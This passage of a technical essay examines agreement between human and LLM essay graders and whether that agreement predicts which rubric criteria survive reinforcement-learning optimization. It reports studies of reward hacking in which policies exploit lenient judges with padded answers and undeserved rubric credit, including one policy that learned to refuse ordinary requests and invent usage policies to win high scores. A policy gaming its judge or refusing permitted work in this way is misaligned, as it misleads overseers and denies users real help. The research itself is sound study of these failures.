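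Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model concentrated on formal correctness, while people were lenient as long as they could follow the message. Their prompts also didn't mention that the writers were learning English, so the model may have held the writers to a native speaker's standard. A halo effect could add to the difference. If people gave essays higher grammar scores for being convincing, a model that followed the rubric and assessed only the grammar would disagree with them and get a lower QWK. The collections have only one reference score per essay, so Kucia and colleagues couldn't separate the model's mistakes from reasonable disagreement.

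With a newer model and a fuller rubric, agreement was lowest on content and highest on language use, as the common view predicts. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 640 short essays by learners of English and compared the results with expert scores. Agreement (QWK) was 0.52 for content, 0.57 for organization, 0.61 for vocabulary and 0.66 for language use. The confidence intervals for content (0.47 to 0.57) and language use (0.62 to 0.70) don't overlap. When the model scored every essay five times, its scores were also less consistent for content (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82) than for language use (0.92). Bai and colleagues left out mechanics, which counts for only 5 percent of the original rubric, so their results cover grammar but not spelling and punctuation.

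The same trait can rank differently from one study to another. Cohesion was Llama's best trait on ELLIPSE, but *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse when three models scored 141 literature reviews by graduate students on nine criteria. The models' scores were relatively close to human scores on grammar and academic vocabulary. On cohesion, which the study defined as the use of connectors, they were consistently more than a point away on a ten-point scale. The models also agreed with one another more than with people in nearly every comparison, so adding more LLM judges to a panel can raise agreement without bringing the scores closer to human judgment.

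LLM judges can also fail on criteria that people find easy. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the same middle-school texts as their human graders. The graders agreed well with one another about introductions, but the model's QWK with them was only 0.291. The model gave a 0 to only 9 percent of the texts that the graders scored 0 for failing to introduce the topic, and to 14 percent of those they scored 0 for the conclusion. In training, such lenient scoring would reward a policy for texts that lack an introduction or conclusion.

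The research as a whole doesn't show whether graders agree more on conventions than on ideas and style. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement between models and people, measured by QWK, ranged from about zero to 0.97, with most values between 0.3 and 0.8. They didn't calculate an average because the studies differed too much in their essays, prompts, models and reporting. More than half of the studies used rubrics with separate traits, but the review doesn't compare agreement across traits. One of the lower correlations it mentions is 0.17, between GPT-3.5's and people's scores for mechanics.

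### Rating conventions and counting errors

No ranking of traits by grader agreement holds across all these studies. In Texas, the ranking depends on the measure, and it almost disappeared when Li and Ng put ten traits on one scale. For LLM judges, it depends on the essays, the model and whether someone corrects for harshness. The evidence that graders agree more on conventions is somewhat better for LLM judges than for people, because both GPT-4.1 and the corrected Llama scores on DREsS agreed with people more on language than on content. But those essays all came from learners of English, and the ranking may differ for fluent writers or for AI systems that rarely make grammatical mistakes.

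People who hold the common view can fairly reply that these studies mostly tested a different kind of criterion from the one they mean. They mean questions like whether a word is misspelled, which a grader can settle with a dictionary. Choosing between a 1 and a 2 for conventions takes judgment. Suppose two graders find the same eight missing commas and one misspelled name in a 400-word essay. One gives it a 2 because the errors never get in the reader's way, and the other gives it a 1 because a careful student would have caught them.

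Published rubrics leave room for this kind of judgment. Li and Ng print an essay that got 3.5 out of 4 for technical quality despite missing articles, because the errors didn't make it harder to read. The Korean rubric came closer to a simple count by setting a threshold of one error per 100 words, but graders still have to find the errors and agree on what counts as one.

The scoring program in Texas has the same difficulty. It computes measures of spelling and grammar for every essay, but it must learn from examples how people turn errors into points. Its conventions score, on a 0-to-4 scale that combines two graders' scores, matched the human score on only 54 to 61 percent of essays in the random sample.

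The Texas test also has a task closer to what the common view describes. Students in each grade rewrote one or more sentences to make them clear and correct, and graders marked the result 0 or 1. Students also answered a question about a reading passage, which graders marked from 0 to 2. Two people gave the same mark 89.7 to 97.2 percent of the time for the rewritten sentences and 67.9 to 84.1 percent of the time for the reading question.

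A shorter scale makes exact agreement easier, as with the essays. But here QWK was also higher on the shorter scale in seven of the eight grades. In grade 4, for example, it was 0.91 for the rewritten sentences and 0.68 for the reading question. The exception was grade 10, at 0.84 and 0.85.

Graders may have agreed more on conventions partly because the task was narrow, with only a sentence or two to consider and a single decision to make. That would also help explain why they agreed closely on whether middle-school texts had an introduction or a conclusion, criteria that have nothing to do with grammar. A fair test would need equally narrow questions about style, such as whether a particular sentence sounds natural, and none of these studies included any.

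## Does agreement between graders predict what survives optimization?

Even if graders agreed more on conventions than on voice, conventions wouldn't necessarily be safer to optimize. That depends on why graders disagree and what graders who agree have in common.

### Random error wastes effort

The earlier model split a grader's score into quality and a personal leaning. The same split works for any random error:

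$$X=T+E$$

Here *T* is the quality the rubric's author wanted and *E* is the grader's error. Under the same assumptions as before, the correlation between two graders is the reliability, *r* = Var(*T*)/Var(*X*).

Now let a grader pick the best of *n* drafts. Write *c<sub>n</sub>* for how far the largest of *n* normal draws lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. For 16 drafts it is about 1.77. The gain in quality follows in three steps:

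1. The winner's score is on average *c<sub>n</sub>* standard deviations of *X* above the mean.
2. The standard deviation of *X* is 1/√*r* times that of *T*, so the score rises by *c<sub>n</sub>*/√*r* standard deviations of *T*.
3. On average, only a share *r* of that rise is quality, so true quality rises by *r* × *c<sub>n</sub>*/√*r* = *c<sub>n</sub>*√*r*.

With 16 drafts, in standard deviations of true quality:

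| Reliability | Rise in score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 0.6 | 2.28 | 1.37 |
| 0.2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

The least reliable criterion has the largest rise in score and the smallest rise in quality, so a developer who watched only the score would think it was working best. It also takes nearly 3,000 drafts with a reliability of 0.2 to get the 1.58 gain in quality that a reliability of 0.8 gives with 16.

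But the gain is positive for any reliability above zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same relationship and point out that if random error were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, with random noise that changed about a third of the labels. The best achievable quality still grew with the amount of data, following a curve of the same shape as without noise. So low agreement alone doesn't show that a criterion will drift.

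### What graders have in common

High agreement isn't enough to show that a criterion is safe either. Let every grader share a bias *B*, such as a liking for long essays:

$$X=T+B+E$$

If *B* is independent of quality, the correlation between two graders is now (Var(*T*) + Var(*B*))/Var(*X*), because shared bias counts as agreement. If *T* and *B* each have a variance of 1 and *E* has a variance of 0.2, agreement is 2/2.2, or 0.91, but true quality accounts for only 1/2.2, or 45 percent, of the variance in scores. Picking the best of 16 drafts by these scores raises quality by 1.77 × √0.45, or 1.19. A criterion with an agreement of 0.6 and no shared bias raises it by 1.37, so choosing the criterion with higher agreement would give worse drafts.

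More graders would widen the difference. Averaging the scores of five graders raises the gain on the unbiased criterion to 1.66. On the biased criterion, even an unlimited number of graders couldn't raise the gain above 1.25, because averaging removes *E* and leaves *B*.

Spelling can have this problem even when graders make no mistakes. In Li and Ng's essays, scores for technical quality correlated at 0.44 with scores for persuasiveness. Picking the best of 16 essays by technical quality would therefore raise persuasiveness by 0.44 × 1.77, or 0.78 standard deviations, about as much as picking by an unbiased persuasiveness score with a reliability of 0.2. But the gain would be zero for a model that spells perfectly in every draft.

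Quality still rises in these examples, and it can fall only if the bias conflicts with quality. Suppose all graders favor ornate wording, and ornate essays tend to argue worse, with a correlation of −0.6 between *B* and *T*. If the variance of *B* is 4 and the other variances stay the same, agreement is 0.93, but picking the best of 16 lowers quality by 0.21. This failure is easy to catch in advance, because the graders already give better essays slightly lower scores on average when scoring ordinary essays. With normal distributions, average quality changes linearly with the score, so it can't rise at first and fall later.

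### One judge and many thousands of verdicts

Much of what looks like random error in a study of agreement is systematic. If one teacher dislikes semicolons and another doesn't, the dislike shows up as disagreement, just as fatigue would. But it affects every essay with semicolons that the first teacher grades. So *E* has two parts: a quirk, which recurs whenever the same grader reads the same kind of text, and noise, which varies from one reading to the next.

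A large and varied panel averages out both the noise in graders' verdicts and their individual quirks. A policy in training usually faces one fixed judge, whose quirks affect every verdict. Over hundreds of steps the noise mostly cancels out, but the quirks keep pushing in the same direction, and the policy can learn them as easily as it learns quality. The same low agreement about voice can come from careless graders, in which case training on voice will be slow, or from graders who each have a settled taste, in which case training will teach the policy one judge's taste.

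Having a judge grade the same text again measures only the noise in its verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts across five repetitions. Judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, but judges that gave a verdict and then a critique trained the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text may just give the policy a more stable target to optimize against.

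Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found signs of both quirks specific to one judge and biases shared between judges. Wang trained small policies on school mathematics problems with a judge that couldn't see the right answers, and measured how badly each judge was fooled. On this scale, 0 means that the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before training, and 1 means that it accepts them all. A Llama judge then checked the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge (0.05 for one policy and below zero for the other), while those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled it (0.07 to 0.36).

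### Errors that cancel out

Some errors lower agreement but have no effect on training. If a judge multiplies every reward in a GRPO group by *a* and adds *k*, the advantages stay the same (*r̄* is the group's average reward and *s* its standard deviation):

$$\frac{(a\,r_i+k)-(a\,\bar r+k)}{a\,s}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used GRPO to train judges of short stories. They wanted verdicts that didn't depend on which story came first, so they gave correct verdicts a bonus if the judge was usually right in both orders. But within each group, either every correct verdict got the bonus, which doubled its reward, or none did. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancelled the doubling, so the bonus had almost no effect on what the judges learned.

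Unlike rank correlation, QWK and Krippendorff's alpha penalize a constant difference between graders. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), an LLM judge and three people rated how harmful 150 responses were. The judge agreed with the people slightly less than they agreed with one another by Krippendorff's alpha (0.786 against 0.807), but slightly more by rank correlation (0.831 against 0.822). This is probably because the judge gave some kinds of response lower ratings on average than the people did.

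The one-point harshness on grammar that Llama showed on learners' essays would cancel out in the same way, provided that it was equally harsh on every draft in a group. Here are two judges who are each one point too harsh on average:

| Draft | Fair score | One point off every draft | Two points off long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, long sentences | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B, long sentences | 4 | 3 | 2 |
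| C, short sentences | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D, short sentences | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The uniformly harsh judge gives A and B an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as fair scores would. The judge who dislikes long sentences gives A and B −1 and the others +1. Training with that judge would teach the policy to write short sentences and make more mistakes, although the judge's average error is the same as the harsh judge's.

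When the verdict is yes or no, the gap between a harsh judge and a lenient one also varies from draft to draft. A judge who fails any draft with an error and a judge who allows up to five errors agree on drafts with no errors and on drafts with more than five. They disagree on drafts with one to five errors, so the first judge rewards removing every error and the second rewards only getting down to five.

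### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The examples here apply them to essays:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The winning essay happened to get a generous reading |
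| Extremal | Optimization reaches texts for which the old relationship no longer holds | Longer essays were better up to 800 words, and the policy writes 5,000 |
| Causal | Raising the score directly doesn't raise the quality that used to accompany it | A spelling checker corrects an essay without improving its argument |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A writer learns which phrases make the judge believe that the essay answers an objection |

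The random-error model covers only the regressional variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to correct for, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change abruptly.

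Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its designers planned for. Two gauges of the same make would presumably still agree in a storm that made both read too low. E-rater's treatment of rare words failed in a similar way, because its weights came from essays with far fewer rare words than BABEL used.

Agreement on student essays can reveal regressional error, but it is poor evidence about the other three variants, because nobody optimized those essays.

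### Rare errors of enormous size

Independent error can also become dangerous if it isn't normally distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, large errors become rare so fast that the highest scores also require high quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score usually comes from one extreme error. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the model it started from. This is possible even with a penalty for moving away from that model, because the policy needs to produce outputs with extremely high reward only occasionally.

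For example, a hypothetical best-of-*n* judge might measure quality perfectly, except that it gives one draft in 1,000 a bonus. The bonus is unrelated to quality, and its size varies so much that the draft with the largest bonus wins.

| Drafts | Chance of at least one bonus | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

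As optimization against the judge continues, quality rises and then falls back to where it began. A study of agreement between graders would probably miss the judge's flaw, because a sample of 200 essays has an 82 percent chance of containing no draft that triggers it. In such a sample, the judge would agree perfectly with any other accurate grader.

In this example the extra selection is useless but harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law, and calls it the strong form when the extra selection does harm. The paper also proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies.

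It is uncertain how much this matters for rubrics. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores roughly consistent with light tails, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. A rubric of yes-or-no verdicts has a maximum score of 1, which limits the size of any single error. But an empty draft can still get full marks, so a policy can exploit the rubric by learning to write such drafts every time.

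### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes when a model optimizes an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a large reward model, the "gold" reward, in place of true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the large model, then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

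They measured pressure by KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as its square root, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient *α* describes the early gain, and *β* describes how strongly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*. Since random error can't make quality fall, they attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. They didn't expect to see the adversarial variant because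 their models were too weak for it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the equation for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues found that the best attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 percent.

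The adversarial variant has since appeared too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model that learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add that the refusal was appropriate. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave such answers high scores. These answers also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The two judges would have wrongly agreed that these answers were good.

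### Do judges that agree more train better policies?

Several experiments compare a judge's agreement on a fixed set of texts with the results of training policies with that judge. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned some judges to reason before scoring and others to score directly. After fine-tuning, the two kinds agreed with the reference judge about equally well. But policies trained with the direct judges soon earned lower rewards from the reference judge, even as their rewards from the direct judges rose. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high rewards from both those judges and the reference judge, partly through the invented refusals.

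In creative writing, Raychev and colleagues found nearly the reverse ranking. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more with a reference judge at every size, but judges that answered directly trained the better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Even within a single training run, one judge trained a better policy at 79.2 percent accuracy than it did later, at 82.3 percent. However, the reference judge came from the same model family as the others and also answered directly, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the direct judges' policies 42 times, which is close to chance.

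Zhang and colleagues found that a less accurate grading format can train better policies. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 made the judge gpt-oss-20b less accurate in all four settings, yet policies trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. Ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more score differences to learn from.

Wang's results are the best evidence that accuracy helps. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). But two judges with nearly the same AUC, 0.83 and 0.84, ended at 0.85 and 0.67 on the measure of how deeply they were fooled. Agreement between graders also differs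 from AUC because it doesn't compare a judge with known right answers, and there are none for voice.

### Measurements that should predict more

The derivations and experiments suggest that the most useful measurement would be an independent grader's scores for the trained policy's own drafts, especially those the training judge scored highest, since extremal failures occur there. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a partial example, in which a judge from another model family rescored 2,000 conversations by a finished policy. The second judge's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the training judge's. This correlation is more informative than the same figure for student essays, though the judges could still share a bias.

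Developers should also compare drafts written for the same prompt, because those are the only drafts GRPO compares. Suppose a judge's random error has a variance of 0.25. If student essays have a quality variance of 1, the judge's reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If 16 drafts by one policy have a quality variance of only 0.1, the same judge's reliability is 0.1/0.35, or 0.29. Ties matter for the same reason, and Zhang and colleagues recommend counting both the share of draft pairs that get equal rewards and the share of groups in which every draft gets the same reward.

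It also helps to count undeserved credit separately from withheld credit. Exposure, from Lyu and colleagues, and the odds ratio from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* are worth computing as early signs of which flaws a policy will find.

None of these predictors has proved dependable so far. Wang screened eight candidates on eight pairings of judge and policy, and selected one whose rank correlation with how deeply judges were fooled was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction before testing it on three new judges. The selected predictor got two of the three pairwise orderings right, while AUC got all three, which a random ordering would do one time in six.

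## What happened when models were trained on rubric scores

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on which kinds of criteria resist optimization. They trained a model on medical and science rubrics, then looked for mistakes by the judges and omissions in the rubrics. Their prompts were questions rather than essay topics, and most of their criteria concern facts, so the results apply to spelling and voice only by analogy.

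### Four training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, in four separate runs. They used 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, training on each set once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the majority of the three reference judges on 83 percent of medical verdicts and 76 percent of science verdicts. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched the majority on 92 percent of both. The other training settings were identical, but they ran each combination only once, so some of the difference between judges could be luck.

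Language models wrote the rubrics, which came from a collection of about 110,000 that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *RubricHub*. Several models drafted criteria from example answers, and a later step merged the drafts. A final step added harder criteria based on the best answers, so that strong models wouldn't reach the top score too easily.

Yang and colleagues print one of these rubrics, which has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some criteria cover the answer itself, such as the peak age of 2 to 3 years. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", at least two uses of each of two medical terms, and a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", even though the rubric also requires a brief answer. A program could check the phrase, the count and the title, but a parent who asked about the age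 range would hardly miss any of them.

### How much of the new credit was undeserved

To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts after every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three reference judges reject:

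$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J* is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and the reference judges unanimously reject 20 of them, the rate is 50 percent. A credit doesn't count as undeserved if even one reference judge accepts it, so the estimate is conservative.

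| Prompts | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

When the policy was trained with the weak judge, most of its apparent improvement late in training was undeserved credit. The reference judges' score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

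The same difference between judges appeared on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and scored 0.316 at step 450. Both policies still scored higher than the untrained model at the end of training.

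The exploitation rate, the share of new credits that are undeserved, can rise even if the number of undeserved credits doesn't. Suppose a policy earns 100 deserved credits and 64 undeserved ones, a rate of 39 percent. If it later runs out of easy improvements and earns only 34 deserved credits, but still 64 undeserved ones, the rate becomes 65 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of undeserved credits also increased during training, so a shortage of real gains can't explain the whole rise, but it may explain part of it.

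Training a larger model didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The reference judges gave these models higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues found a similar split when they trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the score GPT-4o-mini gave the largest model climbed to 72 percent. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and fell to about 28 percent by step 600. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that Claude denied on 41.5 percent of the medical criteria, and denied credit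 that Claude gave on only 2.5 percent. The confirmation is only partly independent because both teams work at Scale AI and used the same weak judge and rubric collection.

### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from their four main runs. For each one, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the judges' explanations and had it write a sentence about why the training judge had wrongly given credit. Grouping the sentences revealed three kinds of mistake.

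One criterion in the medical rubrics illustrates all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. The drafts below are invented.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Draft that a lenient judge might credit | What the draft lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "In pregnancy, plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." | The dilution |
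| Crediting unstated content | 34.6% | "Pregnancy dilutes the blood, so mild anemia is common." | The comparison of plasma with red cells |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | "Pregnancy affects both plasma and red cells." | Which one increases more, and the dilution |

The most common specific mistake, in 32.9 percent of cases, was accepting a draft that met only half of a two-part requirement. The second most common, in 21.1 percent, was giving credit because the draft was on the right topic.

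The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the three shares were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. That is plausible, because both judges read the same criteria, and any judge can give credit to an answer that meets only half of a two-part requirement.

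*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* offers some support. It examines 117 errors by one judge on one dataset, and 96 of them concerned items on which the human raters had disagreed or criteria that could be read in another way. However, those other readings came from looking at the judges' errors, so the fit looks better than it would on new data.

The sorting method may also explain some of the stability. The categories are so broad that nearly any lenient verdict fits one of them, and the same models described and sorted the mistakes of both judges. Two judges' weaknesses could differ quite a bit and still fall into the same category.

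A careful reader can check whether a draft makes each of the statements in the pregnancy example, so exploitation isn't limited to matters of taste. Mahmoud and colleagues don't give a separate exploitation rate for each kind of criterion, and the rate may have been higher for style criteria. But style carried only 11.3 percent of the weight in the medical rubrics they classified, too little to account for most of the undeserved credit.

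### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. The policy reads the rubric and writes ten answers to each test prompt.
2. The researchers compute how probable the policy finds each word of those answers, first with the rubric in view and then without it.
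3. They subtract the average log-probability with the rubric from the average without it.

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\log p(\text{word}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{word}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

If a typical word has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50, or −0.22. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write more like it would with the rubric, even when the rubric is absent.

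Answers written with the rubric in view are a hard target for training to match. Before training, showing Qwen the medical criteria raised the reference judges' score for its answers from 0.25 to 0.75. The model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without seeing the criteria.

The gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97 in each of the four runs. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The weak judge's own score was still rising at or near the end of training, so it did not show that the reference score had peaked.

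Stopping in time helped modestly. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13 percent of the reference score, while choosing the one with the best training score lost 0.45 to 1.81 percent.

The measure also can't detect displacement. Its target is what the policy writes when it follows the rubric, so a quality that the rubric omits may also be missing from the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, although the policy's answers had got worse in ways the rubric didn't score.

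### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found that decline by showing the three reference judges pairs of answers to 500 medical prompts, one from the original model and one from the policy trained with the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they had only general instructions about quality. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the majority chose the trained model when the judges had the rubric and the original when they didn't.

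In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model on the same collection of rubrics, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. They work at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University, so their experiment is a more independent check than the one by Yang and colleagues. The table shows how much training changed the ratings (from 1 to 7) that judges gave medical answers without seeing the rubric.

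| Quality | Mahmoud and colleagues, RubricHub prompts | Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench prompts | Ryu and colleagues, RubricHub prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 | +0.51 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 | −1.13 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 | −4.44 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 | −1.90 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.48 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 | −1.65 |

The policy that Ryu and colleagues trained won only 3.1 percent of medical comparisons with the original model and 38.6 percent of science comparisons. Its medical answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters on average. One answer, about coughs and allergies, signs off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then adds a list of warning signs and signs off again. It then repeats its explanation of the allergies, medicines and precautions in a "detailed" version. The repetition is of little use to a person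 with a cough, but it gives a judge working through a list of criteria more chances to find each item.

Models trained with a stronger judge declined less. In medicine, the overall rating GPT-5.4 gave the trained model fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even with the strong judge, the model trained in science won only 37.6 percent of comparisons. Some of the remaining decline may come from the strong judge's errors, since the reference judges rejected about a fifth of the new credits it gave. But those errors can't explain why the same reference judges changed their preference when they could no longer see the rubric.

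The effects are smaller on HealthBench prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's rubrics being more balanced. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in the ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them when they gave these ratings. The difference must lie in the prompts or in how the policy answers them.

A more serious objection is that the general instructions, though reasonable, emphasized what the rubrics neglected. The judges had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions, so their result doesn't test whether the wording matters.

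Another experiment by Ryu and colleagues suggests that the judge's instructions matter a great deal. One policy, trained with a modified reward, wrote answers averaging 6,748 characters. It won 20.7 percent of comparisons under these instructions and 88.6 percent under a different set. They don't report results under the second set for ordinary rubric training, so the 78.4 percent shows that the answers became worse by one sensible standard, and another standard might give a much smaller figure. The increase in length doesn't depend on any judge's instructions.

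### Why adding text paid

To find out what the rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 percent. The table shows how often the original model and the policy trained with the strong judge met each kind.

| Kind of criterion | Example | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
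|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: specific claim | Plasma increases more than red cells | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence: list of items | At least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Presence: style | Clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Presence: safety advice | Consult a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence: topic | Treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
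| Absence: constraint | No invented eligibility rules | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Absence: no errors | No incorrect medical statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Overall, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Ryu and colleagues found nearly the same changes, from 20.3 to 35.3 percent for presence criteria and from 40.4 to 37.2 percent for absence criteria.

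The shortage of absence criteria was partly deliberate. Li and colleagues gave their criteria only positive weights because LLM judges are inaccurate at spotting faults. Their tests supported this choice, since a model trained without penalties scored 66.2 on HealthBench, compared with 63.2 for one trained with them. But HealthBench is also a rubric, with 76.1 percent of its weight on presence criteria, so it is a poor test of whether leaving out penalties lets faults through. Li and colleagues also describe their model's improvement as balanced, because its HealthBench scores for accuracy, completeness and communication rose together. But the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained also improved on HealthBench, and judges not given the rubric still preferred the original model's answers to HealthBench prompts, though by a smaller margin.

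Such a rubric encourages long answers because one suitable sentence is enough to meet a presence criterion, and sentences added later rarely undo that. A longer answer is more likely to fail an absence criterion, which requires every sentence to be free of a fault.

Suppose that each sentence has a 2 percent chance of supplying a required fact and, independently, a 2 percent chance of containing a forbidden fault. An answer of *n* sentences then meets the presence criterion with probability 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup> and the absence criterion with probability 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>:

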